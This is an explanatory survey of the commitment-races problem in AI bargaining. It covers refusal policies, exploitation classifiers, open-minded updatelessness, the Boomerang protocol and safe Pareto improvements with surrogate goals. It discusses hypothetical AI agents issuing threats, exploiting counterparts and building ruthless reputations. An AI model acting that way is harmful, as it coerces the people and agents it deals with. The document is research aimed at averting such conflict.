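According to Soto, A should try to shape B's incentives if it thinks B's policy is one level less sophisticated than its own, and adapt to B if it thinks B's policy is one level more sophisticated. A has only its prior to decide which assumption to make. Soto considers this choice between shaping and adapting the basic trade-off in all bargaining, and he isn't convinced that all superintelligences will resolve it in similar enough ways to avoid waste.

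Yudkowsky denied that superintelligences would play this game, in which each picks a level of sophistication and whoever picks the higher one gets 9 units. He expects any agent above some minimum of intelligence to play so that an opponent gains nothing by trying to be more sophisticated. The agent would likewise gain nothing by outdoing an opponent that had also reached the minimum. If an opponent were foolish enough to compete over levels, he would refuse every offer below 9, whatever level it chose.

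That last answer is a hardline commitment, though it applies only to opponents that compete in this way. If two agents each mistook the other for such an opponent, both would demand 9 and get nothing.

Soto agreed that a superintelligence could follow Yudkowsky's policy and that most might conceivably do so, but he asked why this was likely. The principle that a policy shouldn't reward greater sophistication is itself an idea of fairness, applied to policies instead of shares, and he saw no reason why every agent should hold it. He asked Yudkowsky to imagine a new superintelligence that believes most others are simulating it and will best-respond to whatever they find. Such an agent wants to be stubborn. It may get nothing when it meets Yudkowsky's agent, but Yudkowsky's agent also loses what it could have had, and the stubborn agent may meet others that yield.

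### A stubborn counterpart may have had good reasons

DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, makes the most systematic case against relying on refusal. He uses the term "Fair Policy" for committing to a fair demand and rejecting unfair ones more often the more unfair they are. He grants for the sake of argument that agents that want a symmetric solution would all pick the same one. Even then, he argues, the policy solves the bargaining problem only if nearly all capable agents adopt it, or if a counterpart can be relied on to best-respond to it.

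DiGiovanni sees no reason to be confident that the counterpart will best-respond. An agent following the Fair Policy doesn't choose its policy by responding to the counterpart, because it wants to avoid exploitation, and the counterpart can reason the same way. The counterpart may decide that many agents will comply with an unconditional demand, and so demand more for itself without considering what this particular agent would do.

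This is relevant to Yudkowsky's claim that only foolish agents race. A conflict always leaves both sides worse off than some deal they could have made, but that doesn't mean either chose badly given what it knew. An agent that expects most counterparts to yield might reasonably accept some risk of a clash, as B does when it demands 8 and enough responders always give way. If a clash did happen, the agent would have been unlucky or had an inaccurate prior, but it wouldn't have reasoned badly.

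DiGiovanni also thinks Yudkowsky's comparison with the Prisoner's Dilemma is misleading. In that game, both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection and need only a way to reach it. Each can commit to cooperate if and only if the other does, as FairBot does. In the ten-unit game, many divisions waste nothing, and the agents disagree about which to aim for. DiGiovanni describes the first kind of problem as posed by nature and the second as posed by other agents. Greater ability helps an agent solve problems posed by nature, but in a bargain the other agents become more capable too.

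A commenter replying to Yudkowsky doubted that even the Prisoner's Dilemma avoids this problem when the players submit programs. One player's program could insist on a biased coin toss that leaves the other player only slightly better off than mutual defection would. Cooperation is the obvious choice in a symmetric game, but several outcomes can look fair in an asymmetric one. The commenter added that agents in a commitment race choose their programs before they know much about each other, whereas Yudkowsky's original argument concerned agents with common knowledge.

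On Samin's post, another commenter made a similar point about threats. Both sides want a fixed policy, the target to make threateners give up and the threatener to make targets give in. Targets have an advantage only if something breaks this symmetry. They might help each other resist, for example, but the commenter thought other differences could favour the threateners.

### A rule for one game

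Wei Dai was less sure than Yudkowsky that commitment races have a good solution even in theory. He had worked on the problem on and off since 2009, and thought everyone else who had tried it was stuck at roughly the same point. Yudkowsky had said what he would do in one particular game, but Dai didn't know how to generalise that reasoning and build it into a decision theory, even as informally as in his own first descriptions of UDT.

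He suggested a less comfortable possibility, that the solution is for everyone to race as cleverly as they can, with some trading and cooperation. An agent would look for the best commitments it could make quickly, while limiting the harm they might do. Dai didn't want readers to think that researchers already know what an AI should do in a race and need only get it to comply.

Yudkowsky agreed that there was a basic structural problem he didn't know how to resolve. He said he had been describing properties a solution would need, to rule out proposals he found naive. In 2024, he repeated that nobody had derived the rule for the ultimatum game from first principles in *logical decision theory*. This family of theories, which includes his own, treats an agent as choosing the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs. He thinks causal decision theory does no better, because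 it can't derive Nash equilibria either. A player has a reason to play its part in an equilibrium only if it assumes the other player has already settled on doing so.

The rule also depends on a prior notion of fairness, which the theory would have to supply, and so does the difference between a threat and ordinary bargaining. Yudkowsky counts it as a clear threat when one party says it will leave both sides worse off than if they had never heard of each other unless it gets its way. He admits that the general concept of a threat isn't theoretically solid.

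A commenter who discussed the problem with Soto sketched a version of this policy for any game played by programs that can read each other. Each program first tries to agree with the other on a joint policy that both regard as best overall. If that fails, Alice's program limits Bob's expected payoff to what he would have received under her idea of the best policy, minus a penalty that gives him a reason to move towards that policy. Within that limit, it gets as much as it can for Alice. Bob's program limits Alice's payoff in the same way, using his idea of the best policy, and gets as much as it can for Bob.

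In the ten-unit game, Alice's fallback amounts to Yudkowsky's rule. Soto accepted that procedures like this might work well for many existing agents. But he objected that before Alice knows anything about Bob, she has no reason to expect that her standard will influence him rather than provoke him to penalise it. He also asked why Alice would risk a crash once she knows Bob is committed, unless she values fairness for its own sake or cares about what would have happened otherwise.

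### A constraint against being exploited

Kokotajlo agreed with Yudkowsky that agents that deserve to be called rational would probably handle these situations gracefully. Yudkowsky's agent isn't a consequentialist in Kokotajlo's narrow sense, since it refuses an offer that would leave it better off. Kokotajlo's doubts are about the AI systems that people will actually build.

Kokotajlo also took Dai's worry further, suggesting that there may be no simple algorithm resembling the known decision theories that does well among many different agents that learn about each other and modify themselves. Many ordinary people, he thought, might outperform the best such algorithm. He therefore proposed looking at less tidy designs, such as an idealised version of a wise and virtuous person working in a secure simulated environment with any tools they need. This person could consult a decision theory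 whenever it seemed useful.

Another of Kokotajlo's designs adds a constraint against being exploited to a standard expected-utility maximiser. While deciding what to do, the agent continually applies a *classifier* that judges whether an imagined situation would amount to the agent being exploited. The agent rules out any action that the classifier flags strongly enough. Alternatively, the agent could give being exploited an enormous negative utility. Kokotajlo suspected that the two versions might be equivalent but wasn't sure.

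The policy then depends on the quality of the classifier. An adversary could look for an exploitative scheme that the classifier fails to flag. For example, the classifier might reject a demand for 8 but accept the same division when the adversary presents it as a fee. A classifier that is too sensitive makes the agent turn down good deals. Giving each of Kokotajlo's two warring AI systems a classifier also wouldn't by itself make them agree on what counts as bullying.

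Kokotajlo thought these problems might be manageable. An adversary that can simulate the agent in detail could search by brute force for schemes the classifier misses, but the classifier could treat anything that looks like the result of such a search as exploitation. The agent would then be vulnerable only if it didn't know the adversary could simulate it. He admitted an agent facing a far more intelligent adversary is probably in trouble anyway.

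A fixed classifier can also become outdated. Kokotajlo suggested letting the agent revise it through moral and philosophical reasoning, as courts reinterpret a constitution. The agent would apply the current classifier to this reasoning too, so that nobody could exploit the agent by talking it into a weaker definition.

Even a perfect classifier would protect the agent from exploitation but not from harm. Kokotajlo accepted that resisting might not be worth it for a consequentialist if enough counterparts had already committed to punishing anyone who resists.

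### Penalties that grow with the overlap

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* no longer makes its original argument, because yielding to rocks with ultimatums can be beneficial. Its remaining proposal is to keep a small overlap between two fixed demands from escalating into disaster.

In the post's example, each side commits to taking 51% of a pie without seeing the other's demand. Each also commits to destroying anything beyond 49% that the other takes, plus half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. If each ends up with a share *x*, then

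*x* = 49 − ½(51 − *x*),

which gives *x* = 47. The demands overlap by two points and the two sides lose six between them. With this rule they always lose three times the overlap, until nothing is left.

According to the post, the extra half point, which may look spiteful, deters greed. If each side only held the other to 49%, a side could demand 70% and lose nothing. It would still get 49% from a firm opponent, and it would get 70% from one that had asked for only 30%. Yudkowsky's rule has nearly the same weakness when some responders always yield.

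In the ten-unit game, suppose A demands 5 and B demands 7. Under the post's rule, B gets 3 units and A gets 1. If some of B's counterparts would ask for only 3, B gains by demanding 7 only when they make up more than half of the counterparts. This rule deters unfair demands better than Yudkowsky's but sacrifices more of the surplus. When the agents honestly disagree, with demands of 6.67 and 5, they lose half the surplus, compared with about a quarter under Yudkowsky's rule when A made the demand.

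The author expected superintelligences to guess each other's demands and biases well enough to keep the overlap between their demands small. In acausal bargaining, each agent would also need a way to reduce what the other receives. An agent can withhold favours it would otherwise have done, but it may be unable to destroy anything in another universe.

### Will capable agents agree about what is fair?

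With probabilistic refusal, agents don't have to agree exactly on what is fair. If the responder thinks 5 is fair and the proposer asks for 5.1, the two lose about 2% of the surplus on average. At 5.5 they lose 9%, and at 8 they lose 37.5%. The policy would make commitment races relatively harmless if capable agents came to hold similar ideas of fairness and expected each other to refuse anything much worse.

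There are some reasons to expect that refusing unfair demands would end the race. DiGiovanni observes that more kinds of agents will accept a fair demand than an unfair one, because fair demands are in some sense symmetric. He adds that evolution tends to favour a preference for symmetric fairness. He therefore doesn't expect aggressive demands to be normal, and thinks smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict. Kokotajlo points out that human cultures have developed ideas of fairness that let people with different interests coordinate without rewarding exploiters. An AI system could study how well each of these ideas has worked, including between cultures whose ideas of fairness differed.

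DiGiovanni nevertheless rejects the argument that capable agents will all find the most effective way to bargain and so must converge. How well a way of bargaining works depends on whom an agent meets, whereas a problem posed by nature may have one method that is best for everyone. An agent that developed among counterparts that usually yield will learn different lessons from one that developed among counterparts that usually fight, so both could be highly capable and still bargain differently.

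Sharing a decision theory wouldn't be enough either. Two agents could both accept UDT but describe the same bargain differently, notice different evidence about each other, or use different shortcuts where exact calculation is impossible. Their choices would then be less closely linked, so neither could assume that choosing a fair policy would make the other choose one too.

Agents might come to agree on what is fair by learning from refusals. The children in Yudkowsky's story gradually do this, so they refuse fewer offers as they play. But a commenter on Samin's post worried that agents become exploitable again if they adjust their standard whenever others refuse their offers. Samin thought that an adult bargaining with aliens probably shouldn't adjust at all, and certainly not towards anything asymmetric. The commenter feared that without adjustment the rule could waste almost as much as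 never giving in, since real bargains involve far more possibilities than ways to divide a single sum.

Soto and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about how much an agent's early beliefs will matter in the end. Soto said he would think eventual coordination much more likely if he became convinced that trapped priors weren't a problem. Yudkowsky's argument applies to agents above some minimum level of intelligence. But DiGiovanni notes that an AI system may have to make high-stakes bargaining decisions before it is very good at bargaining, and pressure to commit early makes this more likely.

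## Can an early commitment be revised without losing its force?

An agent that commits early may leave something important out of its policy, such as an idea of fairness it has never come across. If it can't change the policy later, it may clash with a counterpart over a misunderstanding. But if the agent can make changes, a counterpart that predicts how it makes them may find a way to make it back down. Several proposals are meant to let an agent correct its mistakes without making it easy to exploit.

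### Possibilities the agent never considered

*Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) starts from the difference between being uncertain about a possibility and being unaware of it. A card player is uncertain if she doesn't know whether an opponent holds the ace, and unaware if she has missed one of the rules. Awareness growth means coming to consider a possibility that one's earlier beliefs did not include, as when the player discovers the rule mid-game.

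Ordinary updating can't give probability to a possibility that an agent hadn't considered. Suppose Alice has thought of only two possibilities, X and Y, so her probabilities for them add up to 1. New evidence can move probability between them, but the total stays at 1. If she then thinks of a third possibility, Z, updating leaves it with a probability of zero. She needs a new prior that covers all three.

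When someone discovers a new possibility, a popular rule called reverse Bayesianism keeps the probabilities of the old ones in the same ratio. If Alice gave X 60% and Y 40%, then discovers Z and gives it 50%, X drops to 30% and Y to 20%. The rule doesn't determine how probable Z should be. Some philosophers also reject the fixed ratio, because discovering Z can be a reason to reconsider how likely X is relative to Y.

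An updateless agent has already chosen a policy using its old prior. If it is *closed-minded*, it keeps that policy no matter what it later becomes aware of. This makes it consistent, but the policy may ignore the most important fact about its situation, or require something that a newly discovered rule makes impossible.

An *open-minded* agent works out what its prior should have been when it became updateless, if it had been aware then of everything it is aware of now. From then on, it follows the policy that would have looked best from that prior, among those that fit what it has already done. It still doesn't update this prior on what it has observed.

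### The predictor that always dares

Macé and colleagues illustrate this with a game of Chicken in which a predictor moves first. The predictor foresees Alice's whole policy and plays the best response to it. Alice sees whether the predictor dared or swerved, then chooses. She gets 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves after it dares, and −10 if they crash.

An updateless Alice plans to dare whatever the predictor does, because the predictor then swerves and she gets 0. If her policy were to swerve when the predictor dares, it would dare and she would get −1.

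Suppose there is a probability *p* that the predictor is "crazy" and dares whatever Alice's policy is. Always daring is worth −10*p* on average. Swerving when the predictor dares is worth −1, because both kinds of predictor dare against that policy. Swerving is better when *p* is above 1/10, the loss from yielding divided by the loss from a crash. In the ten-unit game, yielding loses 3 units compared with an even split and a clash loses 5, so the same calculation gives the earlier threshold of 0.6.

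Suppose Alice has never thought of crazy predictors. She plans to dare and is sure the predictor will swerve, but it dares. She then realizes that it might be crazy. If she is closed-minded, she dares anyway, but if she is open-minded, she asks how likely she should have thought crazy predictors were at the start.

If she decides that the two kinds should have been equally likely, always daring would have been worth −5, so she swerves. Macé and colleagues consider even odds unrealistic and suggest she might instead consider how evolution shapes the agents she could meet. If she settles on a probability below 1/10, she dares, even though she can see that she will crash. An agent that simply updated would swerve in either case.

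A normal predictor can take advantage of this. If it foresees that Alice will revise her policy and swerve, it dares to make her think of crazy predictors. The table shows her payoffs.

| Alice's response | Normal predictor | Crazy predictor | Average if equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps her policy | 0 | −10 | −5 |
| Revises it and swerves | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Macé and colleagues also define a more guarded agent, which refuses to revise its policy if that would make it exploitable. In this game it keeps daring and crashes into crazy predictors. They show that no agent can always both follow the policy that looks best from its revised prior and avoid exploitation. They prefer the agent that can be exploited, because it does what it would have chosen if it had been aware of everything from the start.

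A "crazy" predictor need not be irrational, since it might have committed itself for the sake of a principle of fairness that Alice has never thought of. In the earlier bargain where B can use at most 5 units, A demands 6.67 under one standard rule and B demands 5 under another. Suppose A discovers B's rule and decides that the two rules were equally likely from the start. Demanding 6.67 would then have yielded 3.33 on average, while demanding 5 would have guaranteed 5, so A lowers its demand to 5 and they have a deal. If B also discovers A's rule and reasons the same way, it lowers its demand to 3.33. With both demands lowered, 1.67 units go unclaimed, but they would have lost all ten if neither had revised.

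However, a calculating B might present A with an unfamiliar rule because that rule favours B. In the original ten-unit game, suppose A thinks there is an even chance that B is truly bound by the rule, and that otherwise B would settle for an even split if refused. A then expects 2.5 units from refusing. A will accept any rule that leaves A more than 2.5 units, so B can get almost 7.5.

### Does revising the prior restart the race?

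Kokotajlo argued that letting agents revise their priors when they encounter unexpected strategies recreates the commitment race, because each agent then has a reason to commit to unexpected strategies that reward or punish the others. An open-minded victim won't update on a threat, but its awareness will grow, and then it will give in.

One of the proposal's three authors replied that this is no worse than the outcome when everyone is fully aware. If Alice had known about crazy predictors from the start, she would have planned to swerve, and normal predictors would have taken advantage of that too. Another defender added that others can gain only by making the agent aware of things it would have wanted to consider when it committed. Kokotajlo asked why this was less objectionable than ordinary exploitation, since anyone who gives in to threats would have planned to do so if they had known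 the threats were coming.

The defence is stronger if Alice's revised prior depends only on how common crazy predictors are. A normal predictor can then bring crazy predictors to her attention but can't make them seem more likely than they should have seemed before. If she gives extra weight to what a counterpart has just done, she is updating after all. Kokotajlo thought it plausible that a reconstructed prior is harder to influence than ordinary beliefs, because it doesn't change when the agent sees something it had already considered possible, but he doubted that this removed the whole problem.

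He also questioned whether an agent can reconstruct such a prior. Even if it can separate what it has observed from what it has worked out by thinking, what it has worked out may include what its counterparts will do. Suppose A first considers the possibility that B's program outputs a demand for 8, and proves at the same moment that it does. A should then ask what probability it would have given this before finding the proof. How to answer that is the unsolved problem of logical updatelessness, which Macé and colleagues leave open. One of them replied that every theory that needs a prior over logical facts has this difficulty. That is true, but the difficulty still applies here, because B's demand is such a fact.

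Another suggestion is to go back further, and have agents keep the commitments they would have made before knowing who they were or what they valued. In that position, they wouldn't have wanted a destructive race. But they would first have to agree on which agents they might have turned out to be, and an aggressive policy could still look best. If a powerful agent got ten times as much value from each unit of a resource as a weak one, someone equally likely to be either would maximise their expected value by giving the powerful agent all of it.

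Another objection is that Alice loses leverage if she can take back her commitment. If she is almost certain that her opponent is rational and hasn't committed yet, she wants the opponent to know that she can't back down. The commenter who argued this thought that if Alice suspects she has overlooked something, she should include that suspicion in her prior and then decide whether to commit. One author agreed and said this would prevent some bad commitments. But it doesn't tell her what to do when a specific possibility later occurs to her.

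The commenter is right that Alice loses 1 unit against a normal predictor by revising. Whether revising is still worthwhile depends on how often she would otherwise crash. Macé and colleagues accept that an open-minded agent might sometimes choose to become closed-minded, for instance because a fixed policy is easier for others to simulate and is therefore a more effective commitment.

### Paying Omega every week

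*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) gives a broader argument for revising priors. Suppose Omega returns every week to ask for another $100 because the same coin toss landed tails. Had it landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000 for each week in which you would have paid on tails. Judged by your prior, paying is as good a deal in the hundredth week as in the first, so an updateless agent pays forever. Demski expects many readers to feel foolish long before the hundredth week.

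He thinks the trouble is that an updateless agent may never act on what it learns. An agent needs a broad prior to learn about many kinds of worlds, and a broad prior includes some strange worlds. Suppose your prior gave a 50% chance that you live in Lizard World, where lizards richly reward agents whose policy is to update on Earth. Even after seeing that you are on Earth and that there are no such lizards, you would refuse to pay Omega, because the lizards' reward outweighs Omega's under your prior.

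One commenter suggested that worlds that reward a behaviour might cancel out with worlds that reward the opposite. Demski conceded that he had overstated the problem, but he still expected that in many situations an updateless agent with a broad prior would act on possibilities we would consider delusional.

His remedy, *Eventual Learning*, is for the agent to move its prior forward gradually. Let *P*ₜ be the beliefs it would have if it had updated on everything up to time *t*. At time *t*, it chooses the policy that looks best from

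*P*_f(t),

where *f*(*t*) keeps increasing without limit but may lag well behind *t*. For example, if *f*(*t*) = *t*/2, an agent at step 300 uses the beliefs it would have had at step 150. It eventually stops paying Omega for the same coin, but can still pay when Omega tosses a new one.

Suppose A follows this rule and learns at step 150 that B demands 8. Until step 300, A chooses its policy as if B's demand were not yet settled, so it may refuse. After that, it treats the demand as a fact and takes 2. The delay therefore protects A only from demands it has learned about recently, and a counterpart that predicts this will want A to learn about its demand early and decide late.

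Demski also considers keeping UDT and restricting the prior instead. He asks for a prior *P*₀ such that, for every *n*, all the agent's decisions eventually agree with what UDT would recommend from *P*ₙ. The agent then learns without abandoning its original prior, because the lizards and others like them can't influence it indefinitely. Nobody has shown that a rich prior can meet this condition. Demski uses Eventual Learning mainly to show how UDT can fail to learn, and doesn't insist that rational agents must satisfy it.

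The commenter cousin_it asked why an updateless agent needs any of this, since its policy can already be to find out the facts and act on them. Demski replied with the example of an agent that is unsure whether it should make puppies or rainbows, and will see evidence that settles the question. Making puppies is worth 90 if puppies are the right goal, and making rainbows is worth 100 if rainbows are. If the two are equally likely, following the evidence is worth 95 on average and always making rainbows is worth only 50, so the agent follows the evidence, as cousin_it expected.

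But suppose the value of each goal also depends on what the agent would have made if the evidence had gone the other way. Always making rainbows is then worth 200 if rainbows are the right goal and nothing if they aren't, for an average of 100. Following the evidence is still worth 95, so the agent makes rainbows even after learning that it should make puppies. Demski calls goals like these "nosy neighbors" and thinks they are hard to exclude from a broad prior.

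The agent could treat possible worlds as parties to a bargain instead of weighting them by fixed probabilities. In Demski's example, you start with $500 and Omega asks you for $100 five times, always about the same coin toss. If you pay *n* times, you end up with 500 − 100*n* dollars on tails and would have had 500 + 10,000*n* on heads. The Nash solution maximises the product of these two amounts, which is largest when you pay twice. The version of you that saw tails then keeps $300 instead of losing everything. Demski presents this as a rough sketch, and it needs some wider agreement between the two versions, since the one that pays gets nothing back from this bargain alone.

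A commenter objected that no general rule can tell an agent which facts are safe to learn from, because another agent could punish it for learning from any of them. Demski was willing to assume that some of these cases don't arise. He also thought an agent could get part of the benefit of each approach by paying Omega some of the time. The commenter answered that the agent still has to choose one approach in each decision. That choice matters more in an acausal bargain than with Omega's weekly visits, because A may face B only once.

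An agent that revises its prior might also prefer to change itself into one that doesn't. Demski replied in 2024 that nobody had proved UDT itself would stay the same if it could modify itself. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) has since sketched proofs that, under certain conditions, agents maximising expected utility, including agents that use several versions of UDT, keep their properties over time.

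### Choosing what to respond to

An agent can be updateless about some facts and not others. To describe these intermediate cases, Soto says that an agent updates on a fact if it would have acted differently had the fact been different. This makes his notion of updatelessness stricter than the usual one, under which an updateless agent can respond to a fact if its prior favours doing so.

Suppose A could learn three things: how many units there are to divide, whether B demands 8, and whether B would have demanded 8 even if A were sure to refuse. A can commit to ignoring any combination of these, so it has eight possible commitments. Soto arranges them in a *lattice*, a diagram in which each commitment leads up to those that ignore the same facts and more. Ignoring nothing is at the bottom and ignoring all three is at the top. Some commitments can't be ranked against each other. For example,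 an agent that ignores only the number of units is neither more nor less updateless than one that ignores only B's demand.

If A responds only to the number of units, B can't influence its demand, but A will clash with a B that was always going to demand 8. If A also responds to B's demand by yielding, B can get 8 by asking for it. If A responds to the third fact, it follows the earlier policy of yielding only to a B that can't be deterred, and a calculating B can exploit that by posing as one. Any counterpart that knows which facts A responds to has a reason to try to influence A through them.

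Real agents don't have a list of everything they might learn, so they can't specify their commitments item by item. A would instead choose a program that decides whether A may respond to each new piece of information. The program might simply reject anything that contains the word "dare". Or it might run a copy of A's whole reasoning on each item, which would be much harder to predict. The copy could then be influenced by the information it was meant to keep from A.

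A also has to work out what such a program would do before adopting it, which requires learning. It must decide when to stop learning and commit, just as it had to when bargaining, so Soto's trade-off between learning and being updateless also applies to choosing the program. Soto came to doubt that refining the formalism would help much, and thought it more useful to examine which particular kinds of information are dangerous.

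The commitments can be more flexible than a list of forbidden facts. A commenter pointed out that an agent could ignore something with a certain probability, or respond only if at least three of five claims are true. It could also make a provisional commitment and run a demanding computation before undoing that commitment. Agents with less computing power might then be unable to tell whether it was committed. This could keep them from exploiting the way it revises its commitments, but it would also make the commitment less useful, because they wouldn't know they had to adapt to it.

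### Committing to a procedure

An agent could also commit early to *how* it will settle a bargain and leave the terms until later. A commenter on *The Commitment Races problem* suggested a conditional commitment under which the agent and its counterpart first agree on a description of their situation, then apply a rule such as the Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky solution to that description. The agent can keep improving its beliefs after it commits, since the terms will depend on what it believes when the two bargain.

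Settling the facts before making demands could prevent clashes between agents that share a rule but disagree about the facts. Suppose A and B both use the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution to divide ten units. B can use up to 6 units, but A thinks B can use only 5. A demands 6.67 and B demands 3.75, so their demands add up to 10.42 and they get nothing. If they first agree that B can use 6, A demands 6.25 and the demands add up to ten.

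The commenter accepted that the agents still need compatible rules and procedures for agreeing on the facts. Kokotajlo thought the commitment looked reasonable but worried about otherwise cooperative counterparts that didn't want to settle the facts this way. After his own experience with updatelessness, he wanted a stronger reason to think this commitment was safe. *Safe Pareto improvements*, the subject of *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) from the Center on Long-Term Risk, are conditional commitments that don't require agents to agree on what is fair.

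In response, the commenter proposed that the agent follow its procedure unless the counterpart gave reasons that convinced a trusted "deliberation module", a part of the agent that examines arguments. Kokotajlo liked this, provided that the module reasoned from general principles and natural points of agreement. If it instead evaluated responses by their expected consequences given the agent's current beliefs, a counterpart could persuade it just by making a credible threat.

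A counterpart that predicts the procedure will try to influence its inputs. If A thinks B can use only 5 of the 10 units, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives B 3.33. If B can convince A that it could use all 10, it gets 5. Agents that can read each other's programs may find it difficult to pretend, but before A looks, B could change itself so that it really can use all 10. B could also fix a demand before A looks and refuse to take part in the procedure. A then needs a policy for counterparts that refuse, and choosing that policy is the original problem.

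### Thinking about everything except the opponent

Kokotajlo suggested another way to delay setting a commitment's terms. An agent could make one cautious change to itself early on, then keep reasoning about the world while avoiding detailed thoughts about agents that might try to exploit it.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* recommended refusing to model anyone until one has committed. This method is less restrictive, and it lets the agent improve its ideas of fairness before using them. In the earlier example, A didn't know whether best-responders were common or rare, and finding out was worth 0.6 units on average. With this method, A could find this out by studying agents in general, without looking at B's demand.

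However, A has to recognise a dangerous thought before having it. Much of game theory concerns what hostile agents would do, and even estimating how common best-responders are gives A information about B. Kokotajlo hoped, more modestly, that things might mostly work out if agents are wise enough to take this precaution before they learn too much about each other.

B's choice depends on how it expects A to respond when A finally looks. If A will treat whatever demand it finds as settled, B can fix a demand for 8 and wait. If A will choose its own demand before looking and keep to it, B has a reason to adapt, but only if it still can. In that second case, A has made a hardline or fair commitment without looking, though a better-informed one than it could have made at the start.

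### Commitments with a waiting period

The *Boomerang protocol* gives agents time to discover a clash before their commitments become binding. The name comes from a version of Chicken in which a driver throws out the steering wheel and it comes back. The driver can then catch it or let it go.

The protocol needs everyone to record commitments with the same system, such as a powerful international body or the Ethereum network, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. When an agent publishes a commitment, the system records the time. The commitment stays provisional for a fixed period that nobody can shorten. Before the period ends, the agent submits a sealed decision to confirm or withdraw the commitment, and reveals the decision afterwards. The agent may make this decision depend on another agent's decision only if its own deadline comes later.

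In the author's example, two drivers each get −100 if they crash. A driver who dares while the other swerves gets 10, and one who swerves gets −20. The waiting period is one minute. One second into the game, Alice commits to daring. Bob doesn't notice in time, and a second later he commits to daring too. In ordinary Chicken they would now crash. Here, Bob submits a sealed decision to withdraw unless Alice does, and Alice submits one to confirm. When they reveal their decisions, she dares and he swerves.

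A commenter thought this added nothing, since Bob could always have chosen not to commit, and Alice would prefer a commitment she couldn't withdraw. A defender replied that Bob committed only because he hadn't yet heard about Alice's commitment. Alice's position is no weaker, because her decision becomes final before his. The protocol therefore addresses the problem Schelling described, in which a buyer and seller each sign a binding letter before receiving the other's.

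In a game as simple as Chicken, each driver could instead commit to swerving if the other had committed first. The author proposes a delay because agents may not know in advance which commitments will be incompatible, and waiting gives them time to work this out.

#### New races

Any reward for speed during the waiting period would start another race. If agents could end the period early, each would hurry to do so. If they could reveal a decision early, they would use it to pressure the other side. To prevent this, anyone who learns a decision before the deadline can cancel the commitment. If an agent sealed its decision immediately after publishing, others might also infer that it intends to confirm, so the author suggests making everyone wait before sealing a decision. These rules are meant to leave only the race to publish first.

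The winner of that race may have committed to something poor after hardly any thought, so another rule lets the agents improve on the result. Bob proposes that both drivers stop, and offers to declare publicly that Alice is the braver driver and pay her one unit. She would get 11 instead of 10, and he would get −1 instead of −20. Bob also allows Alice to make her decision depend on this offer, even though its deadline is later than hers, so she can safely withdraw her commitment to dare.

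Alice can refuse Bob's offer in the hope of a better one, and the two may keep haggling until they run out of time. One proposal is to set a cut-off for new offers, so that everyone knows which one is the last. That makes the bargaining an ultimatum game with Bob as the proposer.

If Bob can't affect Alice's decision, he should follow the protocol and make his decision conditional on hers. If she withdraws, he gets 10 whether his decision was conditional or not. If she confirms, he gets −20 with a conditional decision and −100 with an unconditional one. But if Alice can predict Bob, his policy may affect her decision even though he has sealed his own. If she expects him to confirm whatever she does, she gets −100 by confirming and −20 by withdrawing. Bob can therefore win despite committing second if he was known to be stubborn before the game began.

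Agents might behave ruthlessly to build such a reputation. Making everyone anonymous would prevent this but would also remove the benefits of a good reputation. Agents could also evade the seal by announcing a decision publicly and paying a reliable third party to submit it. They could even make irrevocable commitments outside the system, which the author considers the hardest problem. Users might agree to penalise such commitments, preferably before anyone knows who would gain most from making them.

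#### Without a shared clock

The protocol requires the agents to agree on when each of them published its commitment. Agents in separate universes have no common ledger to publish on. They might use logical time instead, but each may find that its own decision comes first. They could also imagine the same ledger and work out what would have happened on it, but there are many ledgers they could imagine, and each agent would prefer one on which it had published first.

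Sealing the decisions would fail as well. A seal works because the other side can't read the decision until its owner reveals it, but in an acausal bargain, an agent that can run the other's program can learn the decision before any deadline.

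## Can agents limit the losses when their commitments clash?

Suppose A and B have both committed to demanding 8 of the 10 units, and neither will revise its demand. The Boomerang protocol would have given one of them time to withdraw. Another approach leaves both demands in place but reduces the losses from the clash. Anthony DiGiovanni, who argued that refusing unfair demands won't end the race, works on this approach at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation concerned with worst-case outcomes of advanced AI.

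### A cheaper way to clash

Imagine that A and B are countries and the ten units are a territory. If both demand 8, they go to war. Each has an even chance of winning the whole territory, and each loses 5 units by fighting, so each expects 0.5 × 10 − 5 = 0, the same as in the original game. They could instead tell their negotiators to settle any clash by a lottery with the same odds as the war. Each would then expect 5, because they avoid the losses from fighting.

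| | Both wait | Only A commits | Both commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clashes lead to war** | 5, 5 | 8, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Clashes lead to a lottery** | 5, 5 | 8, 2 | 5, 5 |

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, use a lottery like this to illustrate a *safe Pareto improvement*, or SPI, an idea they take from a 2022 paper by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer. An SPI is a change in how agents play that leaves every agent at least as well off as the original play would have, whatever that play was. If *p* is the pair of strategies the agents would have used and *f* changes them, *f* is an SPI when

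*U*ᵢ(*f*(*p*)) ≥ *U*ᵢ(*p*)

for every agent *i* and every *p*, and some agent does strictly better for some *p*.

The lottery meets this condition because it changes only the outcome in which both countries commit. If each would have committed 60% of the time, the lottery raises its average from 3.2 units to 5. A promise always to split evenly isn't an SPI, because a country that would have got 8 from a yielding opponent would get only 5. With the lottery, each country keeps its own demand, and they need to agree only that the lottery is better than the war, not on what is fair.

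In Oesterheld and Conitzer's version, people send delegates to play for them and can't put probabilities on how the delegates will play. The people give their delegates a different game rather than a target outcome. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Fellows' Spotlight* describes the new game as strategically equivalent to the old one, with better payoffs for everyone. The delegates then make the same choices as before, and those choices lead to better results.

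*Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, April 2026) describes another SPI that is useful against threats. Suppose B might threaten to harm something A values. A designs a successor that also cares about something harmless, such as whether anyone writes out a certain meaningless number a billion times. This added concern is called a *surrogate goal*. The successor gives in to a threat to write out the number exactly as often as it would give in to an equally credible threat of real harm. If writing out the number is slightly easier for B than causing real harm, B will threaten that instead. B extracts about as much as before, but if the successor refuses and B carries out the threat, nothing A originally valued is harmed.

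### Programs that renegotiate

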